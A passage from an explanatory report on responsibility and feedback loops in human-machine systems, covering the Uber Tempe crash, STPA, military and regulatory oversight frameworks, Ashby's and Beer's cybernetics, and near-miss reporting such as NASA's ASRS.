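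The aim is that an inquiry can trace every decision to an identifiable person or role-holder. The chain is weakest at the top, because only one human can be team leader, with responsibility for everything the team does, and she may be referred more of the machine's hardest problems than she can handle. Gillespie anticipates this and has the interface monitor her workload and suggest ways to reduce it. He also accepts that people need enough time for considered decisions and that it will be difficult to measure how much. In one example, the team leader is an elderly person living at home with a care robot. The robot may offer medication but may not force anyone to take it, which is a sensible limit. It seems less reasonable for a frail patient to answer for the robot's other actions, and the healthcare provider that leases out and maintains the robot is a better candidate.

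Gillespie's hierarchy ends with the team leader, so it leaves out her employer and the regulator. It also works only if a referral arrives in time, and in the Tempe crash it came a fifth of a second before impact.

### The last seconds before the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself round a test route in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

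| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected her | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classes her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", predicting that the object will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
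| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in its path, and starts a one-second pause before any emergency braking | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car had been travelling at about 44 miles an hour and hit her at 39. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

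The software discarded its record of Herzberg's movement each time it reclassified her, and it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crossing.

Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard, or the driver time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the car was designed to brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether, not merely to make it less severe.

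### From the safety driver to the federal regulator

The NTSB's report does not use STAMP, but its findings can be sorted by Leveson's four conditions:

| Controller | Goal | Power to act | Model | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Watch the road and take over in an emergency | Wheel and brake | Probably expected the car to cope | Was looking down |
| Driving software | Follow the route and avoid collisions | Could brake, within limits | Had no goal of crossing for pedestrians away from crossings | Detected Herzberg but never classed her correctly |
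| Uber's test group | Develop the system, without a formal safety plan | Controlled design, staffing and discipline | Underestimated how far attention would lapse | Had cameras facing the drivers but rarely reviewed the video |
| Arizona | Allow testing with few conditions | Could require permits | Did not assess Uber's safety plans | Received no application |
| Federal regulator | Vehicle safety, without discouraging innovation | Could set standards | Had no method for assessing such systems | Relied on voluntary reports that it did not evaluate |

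The driver's row is the simplest. The board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and found that such a driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the website of the *Arizona State Law Journal*, raises the question of whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That is a fair criticism of the alert, which no human could have used, but a weaker defence of the driver, because her duty was to watch the road and she could have started doing so long before the alert.

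According to the NTSB, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She had put her phone there, and it streamed a television programme throughout. The board called this a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Complacency can more easily explain her drifting attention than her starting a programme before the drive.

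Uber's group had removed two other safeguards. One was Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulation, its system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre restaged the crash on a closed course and also found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

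The other lost safeguard was a second employee, who sat beside the driver and recorded events on a laptop until the autumn of 2017. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for this task and removed the second employee, which let it run more test cars. The change took away someone who might have seen Herzberg or told Vasquez to put the phone down, and it gave Vasquez another reason to look away from the road.

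The company also had feedback it could have used. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against using phones, dismissed nine and retrained nine. Yet it usually watched videos of drivers only after someone had reported a possible offence, and investigators found no sign that it had ever checked Vasquez's. Drivers also often met people crossing the road away from crossings, and their training covered this, but the software did not include it among the goals it could assign to pedestrians. The group had no safety department, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, doubled as safety manager.

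Arizona's 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside or outside the car, be able to direct it if necessary. A new order, issued 17 days before the crash, required developers to submit a written declaration for cars with no one inside. Uber had an operator in its car, so it did not have to submit one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, had none for automated driving. It invited developers to submit safety assessments but neither required nor evaluated them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

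In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. The NTSB noted that this division may not suit a test car, because it can be unclear whether the computer or the person is in control. Each level of government could assume that the other was overseeing the combination of person and computer, a gap similar to the one between driver and machine that analysts use STPA-Teaming to look for.

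### The investigation and the prosecution

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs; and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. The board did not list the federal regulator, though it criticised the regulator at length elsewhere and directed two recommendations to it.

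Only one of these parties faced criminal charges. The local county attorney had previously worked with Uber and passed the case to the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019). That office found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in a letter quoted in WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019). Jones Day (2019), a law firm, notes that the office did not explain this finding. In the same letter, the office recommended that the police investigate the driver's conduct further, Insurance Journal reported.

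Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was inevitable.

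The plea also left a factual dispute unresolved. The defence maintained that the television programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a work phone on her knee, running a messaging program used by Uber's employees. She had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records contradicted this. A trial might have established what she was looking at. If it was work messages, Uber would appear to have played a larger part in distracting her.

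The outcomes partly fit Elish's moral crumple zone. Vasquez, the person nearest the machine, was the only one convicted of a crime, but had more control than the operators Elish has in mind. The timing of the decisions may also matter. The county attorney cleared Uber in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, and Vasquez was charged ten months after it. But the county attorney and the NTSB applied different standards, and a company can run a dangerous test programme without committing a crime that a prosecutor could prove.

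### Evidence that the method works

Sorting the Tempe findings into a table is easier than it looks because the analyst already knows what went wrong. STAMP can describe any accident as a constraint that nobody enforced, so fitting a past case is weak evidence that it is better than other models. A fairer test is whether STPA can find a problem before anyone knows about it.

In Leveson's view, the best such comparison concerns a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, a team of experts analysed it using HAZOP, an established method that considers how conditions such as flow or pressure might deviate from normal. They recommended 436 actions. A missing valve function later contributed to a hydrogen fire at the plant, and none of those actions covered it. A separate team of STPA experts, who knew nothing of the fire, then analysed the same design and identified the fire's causes and the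 corrections the plant had needed. The STPA team had less than half as many people and less than half the time.

The result is impressive, but the choice of plant favoured STPA. HAZOP had already missed something important there, so it could not have outperformed STPA at finding it. A balanced study would also include plants where HAZOP had foreseen an accident, to see whether STPA would miss any. It would count false leads too, because a method that generates enough warnings will eventually include the right one. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist, and thinks many published ones are unfair to STPA because their STPA teams were inexperienced. That may well be true, but it also suggests that STPA takes considerable skill to use well.

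Another weakness is that independent analysts may draw different control structures for the same system. Leveson criticises the chain-of-events approach partly because the choice of events is subjective, but an analyst drawing a control structure also has to choose which controllers to include. The table above, for example, omits the city of Tempe, which had laid bricks on the central reservation in a pattern that looked like a footpath leading towards the road, next to signs telling people not to cross. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. An analyst who included the city as a controller might recommend better road design, which an analyst who left it out might never consider. Leveson says that whether trained analysts can carry out the analysis still needs study.

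These doubts are about how much to trust a finished analysis, and are a weaker reason not to do one. An Uber engineer who had checked "safety driver brakes" against the four kinds of unsafe control action would have had to consider the driver braking too late, and then explain why the software gave no warning for a second in exactly that situation.

### Who should answer for a failure of control

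A control structure helps assign forward-looking responsibility because it shows who could enforce each constraint and what they would need to do so. It also helps with accountability, since anyone who held a control action can explain how they used it. It is not enough to assign blame, because it does not establish what each controller could have foreseen or avoided. Leveson regards blame as a legal or moral matter, not an engineering one, and thinks looking for it gets in the way of understanding an accident.

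Tracing an operator's mistake to failures higher in the control structure need not excuse anyone, though critics may suspect that it does. The mistake might come from poor training, the training from a careless company and the carelessness from an absent regulator, and so on up to a legislature that never voted on the matter. The Dutch inspectors who relied on Shell's paperwork were themselves short of resources, so that reliance could be traced to whoever set their budget. Even so, both Vasquez and Uber had a control action available and a reason to use it. She could have put her phone away whatever Arizona's rules were, and Uber could have watched its own videos whatever she did.

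The structure does not show how to weigh one against the other. It also does not distinguish a controller who ignored a known danger from one who had no way of learning about it, so a court has to establish that separately. US law bars claimants from using any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil action for damages, so if Herzberg's family had not settled, they would have had to prove Uber's failings again from the underlying facts.

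## Feedback loops linking operation, design and government

A safety control structure shows who should send feedback to whom, but not how long the feedback takes. Uber's managers could have watched a driver's video on the evening of her shift, whereas a federal regulator that learned of the same problem would probably have needed years to write a standard. Several researchers have therefore described human-machine teams as sets of control loops that run at different speeds, in which people at each level direct the level below and learn from what happens there.

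### Designers and evaluators

The simplest version of the feedback loop comes from the 2012 paper in which Flemisch and colleagues proposed the ability rule. The paper describes a "meta-system" around the driver and the car, made up of the people who develop and evaluate the car, along with their equipment. Developers decide how the car behaves. Evaluators look at the results, for instance after an accident, and what they learn goes into later designs.

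The model treats everyone outside the car as one group, which would include both an engineer who can lengthen a warning within a month and a ministry that needs five years to change traffic law. A driver who reports a late warning needs to know which of them can help her. The feedback also goes into future systems, so an improvement may never reach the cars already on the road.

### The SOTEF loop at a military base

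Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, describe a Socio-Technical Feedback (SOTEF) loop made up of four nested loops: governance, design, development and operation. Each larger loop sets limits for the smaller ones, takes longer to complete and should change in response to feedback from them.

The example is an invented military base in a city. For months, attackers have been driving cars full of explosives at its gate, looking like ordinary traffic until they accelerate. Even when guards recognise an attack, they have very little time to respond. The base commander has therefore authorised RivalReveal, a set of remotely activated rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle. Once a guard gives the order, the guns fire automatically within a predefined target zone. The site is so cramped that staff may be inside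 the zone and could be hit. The guard could also mistake a harmless car for an attacker or miss a real one.

In the governance loop, officials review the weapon under existing law before anyone uses it and pass the resulting limits to the designers. The officials should then hear whether their rules work in practice. Heijnen and colleagues think this feedback is rarely organised. Committees and public debates tend to be one-off, and officials learn from particular systems haphazardly, when events draw attention to a problem.

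In the design loop, designers turn laws and values into requirements and divide the work between the guard and the guns. At the base, the requirements cover the guard's screen and controls, and what the guns do automatically if something fails. Designers also send ideas to government, because a new use for AI may raise questions that existing rules do not cover. Their hardest job is making laws and values specific enough to build from. An engineer cannot use "protect bystanders" until someone has decided, for example, how the guns should detect a person in the zone and whether detecting one should stop them firing.

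In the development loop, engineers build and test the system, and the organisation prepares to use it, including by devising training for the guards. Heijnen and colleagues insist that developers should not make moral choices that belong to the design. If the guns detect people poorly at night, for example, an engineer should ask the designers how many missed bystanders are acceptable rather than deciding it alone. Taken literally, this rule would stall most projects, because almost every threshold trades one kind of error against another. It is workable only if designers specify where developers have discretion, which Heijnen and colleagues also recommend.

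The operation loop starts when the commander decides whether to use the guns at all. If the commander does use them, someone has to configure them for this particular gate, for example by drawing the target zone. Heijnen and colleagues note that discussions of responsible AI often skip this step between development and use, and that methods to support it are lacking. The loop then includes the guard's order to fire and any review afterwards.

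To see what people might learn from each loop, suppose the original example also included an incident in which the guns killed a taxi driver who had sped up to get out of another car's way.

| Loop | What people there would need to learn | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | How the taxi looked to the guard, and how long she had | The target zone, the guards' training, or whether to use the guns |
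| Development | Whether the software had marked the taxi as hostile | The images used to train it |
| Design | How often innocent drivers speed up near the gate | The road layout, or the evidence a guard must have before firing |
| Governance | How often such mistakes happen at all bases with these guns | Whether the law allows such guns in cities |

The commander could move the target zone that afternoon, which might protect the next taxi driver at this gate. Drivers at other bases would benefit only if the report also reached the designers and officials.

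### Response times and responsibilities

Heijnen and colleagues list 15 methods and functions that could put the loops into effect. They give each a response time, the time between an act of control and the behaviour it is meant to affect. They class response times under ten seconds as immediate, up to a day as medium and more than a day as long, but note that the real values depend on the situation. All nine methods that belong to governance, design or development have long response times. They include choosing training data, auditing algorithms and putting a fence around the area where a machine works. Only four of the 15 act within a day, all of them in operation. One is telepresence, in which a person takes remote control of a surveillance robot when something unexpected happens.

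Once a car accelerates towards the gate, only the operation loop can still affect what happens to it, so everything else must already be in place. A ban on using an AI system in urban areas, one of the examples on the list, would have kept RivalReveal away from this base.

In the SOTEF loop, each group's responsibilities depend on the methods a project chooses. This is sensible because a gun and a logistics program need different safeguards. People who develop a method are responsible for explaining its strengths and limits, and people who choose to apply it are accountable for the consequences. But SOTEF makes no one responsible for the connections between the loops. Heijnen and colleagues say that people with an overview of the system should direct the reviews, but do not say who those people are. On a York responsibility map, the duty to tell the designers about the taxi would probably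 get the guideword "missing".

Heijnen and colleagues acknowledge several other difficulties. The people who ought to take part may lack time or money, or may stay away to protect their independence. The approach also relies on openness and willingness to cooperate, which are rare in practice. People find it hard to put their values into words because moral judgements often begin as emotional reactions, so the team suggests using scenarios and virtual reality to draw them out. Local residents are especially difficult to involve because, although they drive past the guns every day, people running military projects are not used to consulting them. Even with all these problems solved, none of the listed methods would guarantee acceptable behaviour.

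### Direct and indirect control

Governments can sometimes act as quickly as operators. When US forces raided Osama bin Laden's compound, the president could follow events from the White House and call off the mission. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) uses this as an example of direct control, in which someone perceives a situation and acts on it while it is happening. A driver with her hands on the wheel also has direct control. The president could have it from several levels up because he had a live connection and only one raid to follow.

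Indirect control works by feedforward. Governments and armed forces write rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may use force. Trainers teach these rules to soldiers, or engineers build them into machines, and someone applies them months or years later. A court may judge the result. At the base, the guard's order is direct control, and the target zone drawn beforehand is indirect control.

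The model places both kinds in one diagram. The human-machine team is in the middle, surrounded by layers for connected systems, organisations, society and the planet. The bow-tie shape comes from safety engineering, where analysts put a hazardous event at the knot, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Flemisch and colleagues allow any critical moment at the knot, with the decisions that led to it on one side and its evaluation on the other.

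The people who write a rule have less indirect control over its effects as time passes and systems become more complex, because they can predict less of what it will lead to. Eventually, most observers would no longer call this control. Officials can then be responsible only for the effects they could foresee when they wrote the rule, like a commander who sends out a weapon he cannot recall.

Share trading shows what can happen when machines act too fast for people to control them directly. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs and other factors caused a "flash crash" in the stock market that unfolded faster than any person could follow. The outer feedback loop worked only after the crash, when regulators added new rules.

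Flemisch and colleagues describe the diagram as a rough mind map with an imprecise time axis. A design team can use it as a reminder to consider the legislature or the courts, but cannot use it to tell whether a correction will arrive in time.

### Verdiesen's nine cells

The Dutch researcher Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues sort controls more strictly, by three layers and three periods. The technical layer covers the machine, the socio-technical layer covers the people who work with it, and the governance layer covers the institutions that oversee them both. Boardman and McNeish consider this perhaps the most comprehensive framework in the literature and give examples for every cell, some of which appear here:

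| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Law, standards, legal review of weapons | Doctrine, rules of engagement, legal advice to commanders | Evaluation of policy, sharing of good practice |
| Socio-technical | Training, division of tasks between people and machine | Operating procedures, compliance checks, records of who is responsible | Incident analysis, reports of failures and misuse |
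| Technical | Testing, review of training data | Limits for the particular mission, monitoring for unexpected behaviour | Use of mission data to retrain the system |

Independent oversight may be missing even where the framework's table has an entry. When Verdiesen and colleagues first filled in the framework from academic literature, they found no process for the top middle cell, which covers an institution's oversight of a weapon while it is in use. Dutch military practice offered a candidate in the targeting process, in which planners and commanders repeatedly choose targets, approve attacks and assess the results. But the armed forces run this process themselves, so the oversight is not independent. Boardman and McNeish's examples have the same problem. Doctrine and rules of engagement guide a mission under way but are written beforehand, and a commander's legal adviser is not an outside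 overseer.

Autonomy can also leave the central cell empty, because the operator of a fully autonomous weapon sets its goal but does not control the particular actions it takes. Compliance checks and good records still help, but they do not let the operator change the attack.

Verdiesen and colleagues also looked at whether lessons from a completed mission inform the instructions for later ones. In the Dutch case, they often don't at the highest level, because the United Nations or NATO writes the mandate but the Dutch government evaluates the mission, and a national evaluation does not easily influence an international mandate. At lower levels, the armed forces control both the rules of engagement and the reporting, so they can revise the rules in response to their own reports. This suggests checking, for any feedback loop between levels, whether the organisation that receives the lesson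 also has the authority to change the next set of instructions. If it doesn't, someone needs an explicit duty to pass the lesson on to an organisation that does.

### How a fast loop outruns a slow one

Even a complete loop can be too slow. In an invented example, a company's delivery vans run software that adjusts how much room they leave when overtaking cyclists, starting at 150 centimetres. Each week, a slightly smaller gap saves time and causes no collisions, so the software reduces it by another 5 centimetres. The regulator considers anything under 130 centimetres unsafe, and the fifth weekly reduction takes the gap below that limit.

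After five weeks, the gap is 125 centimetres and the regulator notices. The regulator takes eight weeks to check the data, hear the company's side and enforce an order, while the software keeps narrowing the gap by 5 centimetres a week. When the order takes effect in week 13, the gap is 85 centimetres. The additional loss is the rate of change multiplied by the delay, or 5 × 8 = 40 centimetres.

The wording of the order also matters. If the regulator tells the company to widen the gap by 5 centimetres, which was the right correction in week 5, the vans will leave only 90 centimetres, which is still unsafe. An order to restore the gap to 130 centimetres would work however far it had shrunk.

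| Change to the example | Gap when the order takes effect |
|---|---|
| None | 85 cm |
| The regulator starts its eight-week process when the gap reaches 140 cm | 100 cm |
| The regulator needs four weeks instead of eight | 105 cm |
| The software makes one adjustment every four weeks | 115 cm |
| The software has a built-in minimum of 130 cm | No order needed, because the gap never falls below 130 cm |

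Slowing the software updates helps more than halving the regulator's delay, which is awkward for the company because it may see frequent updates as good engineering. The built-in minimum works best because it puts the regulator's limit inside the fast loop. But it depends on someone knowing in advance that passing distance matters, and on the vans measuring it correctly. If 130 centimetres is too close at high speed, vans that obey the limit will keep endangering cyclists until the regulator changes it through the slow loop.

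By the ability rule, this regulator can't be responsible for preventing each weekly adjustment because it has too little time, but it can be responsible for setting the minimum early and revising it when evidence comes in. The company can be responsible for not changing its vans faster than anyone can check them.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A regulator may respond too slowly, but it may also face more kinds of problem than it has kinds of response. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby analysed this second difficulty in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), using "variety" for the number of states of a system that an observer can tell apart. If a regulator always makes the same response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, so it does not reduce the variety of outcomes. With two responses, it can at best halve that variety. To hold the outcome constant, it needs at least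 as many responses as there are disturbances to counteract.

An online article, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, gives a formula that also allows for buffering, meaning anything that absorbs disturbances passively:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) that of disturbances and V(R) that of the regulator's responses, while K is the reduction from buffering. These quantities can be subtracted if variety is measured in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Suppose the guard at the gate faces 16 kinds of situation (4 bits) and has four responses (2 bits): fire, sound a warning, lower a barrier or do nothing. At least 2 bits remain, so she cannot reduce the outcomes to fewer than four. If concrete blocks remove 1 bit by forcing every car to approach slowly, at least two outcomes remain.

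The guard needs only enough responses to avoid the bad outcomes, because several outcomes may be acceptable. For example, it doesn't matter whether an innocent driver stops at the barrier or turns round. Even with enough responses, the guard can still fail if she doesn't choose the right one in time.

### Beer's Viable System Model

The management theorist Stafford Beer applied Ashby's law to organisations. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) explains that a manager whose responses cannot match the variety of events must reduce the variety coming in, increase the variety of the responses, or do both. He was impatient with requests for a simple control system that could not go wrong. He wrote of such controls that "so far from not going wrong they cannot go right", because they have too few responses.

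Beer's model describes five functions that an organisation needs to be viable, which he defines as capable of independent existence. System One does the work, and System Two keeps the working units from getting in each other's way. System Three manages present operations and allocates resources. System Four watches the outside world and plans ahead, and System Five sets policy. In a delivery company, these might be the vans and their remote operators, the people who schedule routes, the operations managers, the planning department and the board. One person can perform more than one function.

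The structure repeats at every scale, which Beer calls recursion. Each depot should have all five functions of its own, so that it can deal with most of its problems without the board having to understand every van. The company also belongs to a larger system that has the same five functions.

Each level of an organisation summarises the routine reports it passes up. This keeps the board from being overwhelmed, but it can also remove a warning. Beer's model therefore includes "algedonic" signals, from the Greek for pain and pleasure, which bring exceptional news to the top quickly. Graves (2018), in *Pervasives and the VSM algedonic link*, compares them to the signal that stops a car assembly line and warns that standard diagrams of the model often leave them out.

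Designers can make such an alarm escalate gradually or send it straight from a van's operator to the board. A gradual alarm goes up a level whenever the people who received it have not resolved the problem within a set time. If a van's brakes respond late, the depot might have an hour to deal with it before the alarm goes to the operations managers, who might have four hours before it goes to the board. This keeps many problems that the depot can solve from reaching the board, but a direct alarm is better when hours matter or when a manager in the middle has a reason to keep the problem quiet.

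### A regulator with thousands of fast machines

A regulator with 20 inspectors could not follow the decisions of 10,000 automated vans that each make several a second. Ashby's law explains why hiring another 20 inspectors would make little difference. Beer's two remedies are more promising, but each has a drawback.

The regulator can reduce incoming variety by looking at summaries, samples and broad classes of event, but a summary may omit the detail that matters. For example, monthly collision figures would not have shown that the gap between vans and cyclists was shrinking, because no van had yet hit anyone.

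Because all the vans run the same software, the regulator can correct 10,000 of them with a single order, whereas an order to 10,000 human drivers would have uneven results. A single bad update can also make 10,000 vans dangerous overnight. The regulator could require the company to install each update on a few hundred vans first, which would limit the harm and give the regulator more time to respond.

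Collecting more detail about incidents helps a regulator only if it can respond to different incidents in different ways. Beer makes this point about psychiatry, which he thought had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments. A regulator that has 50 categories of incident but can only approve or ban a vehicle has much the same problem. Britain's planned scheme for automated vehicles is better in this respect, because the regulator will also be able to demand changes or impose fines.

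Alarms sent straight to the regulator, bypassing the company, would warn it of dangers sooner, but a large fleet would produce too many false ones. If each of 10,000 vans raises a false alarm once every 100 days, the regulator will receive 100 a day. If a real emergency occurs once a week, there will be 700 false alarms for every real one, and the inspectors will soon stop taking them seriously. A better trigger might be the same fault in several vans within an hour, which is less likely to happen by chance. This would miss serious faults that occur in only one van, so the company would have to remain responsible for those.

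Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, objects that attempts to apply the law to human institutions are arguably "more art than science". The objection is fair. Ashby's argument is sound for a system whose states one can list, but nobody can list the states of a transport company, and the number would depend on which differences the observer thought important. The figures for the guard at the gate have the same weakness. Beer answers people who find the law too obvious to be useful by asking why managers keep acting as if it were false. That is a good argument for checking whether a regulator has enough kinds of response, but it doesn't show how to calculate how many are enough.

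### Models in use and models on paper

Only Beer's model has a record of large-scale use.

| Model | What people have done with it |
|---|---|
| Loop through designers and evaluators | The HAVEit team tested handovers of control in simulators and research vehicles before adding them to demonstration cars, but did not study years of feedback from ordinary drivers |
| SOTEF loop | A proposal: in 2024 its developers were still working out how to apply it to realistic cases |
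| Bow-tie model | A proposal: its developers have drawn diagrams for several subjects, including cognitive warfare, but not shown that using them improves control |
| Verdiesen's framework | Its developers used it to classify existing Dutch military controls and ran a simulation of surveillance drones that checked each flight against limits set beforehand |
| Law of requisite variety | A mathematical result, which people apply to institutions by analogy |
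| Viable System Model | Beer and others have applied it to real organisations, most ambitiously in Chile |

Beer worked with Salvador Allende's government in Chile from 1971 to 1973 to help manage its state-owned industries. The project used telex machines to send production figures from factories to the capital, and it ended with the military coup of September 1973. It showed that people could build part of such a system in a real economy. It is much weaker evidence that the system managed the economy better than ordinary administration would have, because the project was short and had no comparison case.

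Beer also reports that other researchers have confirmed the model, mostly in studies of management. He mapped one organisation after another onto it and checked whether the same structure appeared. As with STAMP, a good fit is weak evidence, because a model this general also fits badly run organisations. A more demanding test would measure how long an operator's report of a known fault takes to reach someone who can correct it, before and after an organisation changes its feedback loops.

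## Getting reports from operation to those who can act on them

Suppose the delivery van's operator gets another late alert, but this time she brakes and the van hits nothing. Near misses like this are much more common than crashes and offer lessons with far less harm. But no police officer or federal investigator will investigate this one, so the engineers who could make the alert come earlier will hear of it only if the company's own reporting works.

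### From a near miss to a correction

Seven things have to happen before the van's warnings reliably improve:

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The operator or the software notices that the alert came too late | She assumes she was slow, and the software counts any alert as a success |
| Recording | The van saves its sensor data, the time of the alert and her braking | The van overwrites the data after an hour |
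| Reporting | She sends a report to the depot | The form takes 20 minutes, or she expects her manager to blame her |
| Classification | The depot files it under late warnings | The depot files it under harsh braking |
| Routing | It reaches the engineers who set the alert | It reaches the training department |
| Action | The engineers lengthen the warning | They wait for more cases |
| Confirmation | They check that later alerts come in time, and tell her so | They never check, and she stops reporting |

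If each of the seven steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, only 48 per cent (0.9⁷) of near misses would lead to a confirmed correction. Perfecting one step would raise this to just 53 per cent. If operators reported only one near miss in ten and the other six steps still worked nine times in ten, the figure would be about 5 per cent. A company therefore gains most by repairing its worst step, but that step may be hard to find, because near misses that nobody reported do not appear in the records of later steps.

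Misclassifying a report can do more harm than losing it. If the depot files the event under harsh braking, the operator may have to take a course in smoother braking while the warning stays as short as before. The company's records will then show a staff problem that the company has dealt with.

Managers can also deliberately stop reports from leading to action. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and Leveson writes that the refinery discouraged staff from reporting safety problems upwards. Audits found serious risks anyway, but managers did not intervene. The information had already reached people with the authority to act, so more reporting forms would not have helped.

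Leveson points out that leaks, which chemical companies often count as an early warning, would not have revealed the growing risk before the industry's major accidents of recent decades. She proposes monitoring the assumptions on which a design's safety depends. The van's design assumes that its operator has time to respond, so every alert that gives her too little time should produce a report, even if she copes. Boardman and McNeish also want armed forces to have ways of reporting any loss of human control over AI, as well as mistakes. People can lose control without making a mistake or causing harm, and a scheme that covers only errors and injuries will miss those cases.

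### What each recipient needs

The late alert is useful to four people, each of whom needs it in a different form.

| Recipient | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A prompt cue | "Stationary car, 60 metres", while she can still brake |
| Designer | A log from which engineers can reproduce the event | Sensor data, software version, time of the alert, her steering and braking |
| Manager | A pattern | Late alerts occur mostly in fog, and to operators who are watching six vans |
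| Regulator | A rate | Late alerts per 1,000 hours, which every company counts in the same way |

A log would overwhelm the operator, who has a second to act. A regulator may learn from a rate that one fleet is worse than another, but engineers cannot work out from it why the alert was late. The company should keep detailed logs and calculate rates and patterns from them, because it cannot reconstruct a log from a rate. But a log detailed enough for the designer also records everything the operator did, and her employer could use it to discipline her.

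Regulators need rates because a count mostly reflects how much a company drives. Suppose company A reports 12 takeovers (times a person had to take control from the machine) in 10,000 hours of driving, and company B reports 6 in 2,000 hours. Company B reports half as many takeovers but has the higher rate, at 3 per 1,000 hours compared with 1.2 for company A.

A: 12 ÷ 10,000 × 1,000 = 1.2 takeovers per 1,000 hours

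B: 6 ÷ 2,000 × 1,000 = 3.0 takeovers per 1,000 hours

Fleet B has half as many takeovers as fleet A, but its rate is two and a half times as high. The higher rate is a reason to look more closely at B, but it does not prove that B's vehicles are worse. If both fleets had the same underlying rate, B would still have at least six of the 18 takeovers about 7 per cent of the time. B may also drive on busier streets, or it may tell its operators to take over at the first sign of trouble, a practice that would make its vehicles safer.

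Differences in how fully operators report can mislead a regulator even more. If A's operators report only 40 per cent of their takeovers and B's report all of them, A had 30 takeovers and both companies have a true rate of 3.0. A regulator that penalised the company with the higher reported rate would be penalising B for reporting all its takeovers.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

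The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a national reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the programme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to it.

At least two experienced analysts read each report. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can deal with it. NASA removes names and other identifying details, returns the identifying part of the form to the reporter as proof of submission, and adds many of the reports to a public database. It also publishes a monthly newsletter about them. But NASA cannot order an airport to repaint a runway or an airline to change its training, so the system can send reports to the people able to fix a problem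 but relies on them to act.

The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will not fine the reporter or suspend her licence, provided that the violation was unintentional, she reported it within ten days, and the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years. It may still put the violation on her record. These protections do not cover accidents, crimes or lack of competence. They also do not bind her employer, which could still dismiss her if it found out what had happened.

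People send ASRS roughly 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that they trust it. Clearer evidence that protection increases reporting comes from Denmark, which in 2001 made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers but also confidential and largely free of punishment. Peter Nørbjerg, of the Danish air traffic control company Naviair, wrote that reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The events themselves are very unlikely to have become 60 times as common, so controllers must have left most of them unreported before. The increase in reports is not evidence that protection reduces accidents, however. Flying has become much safer since 1976 for many reasons, and no comparison isolates the contribution of ASRS.

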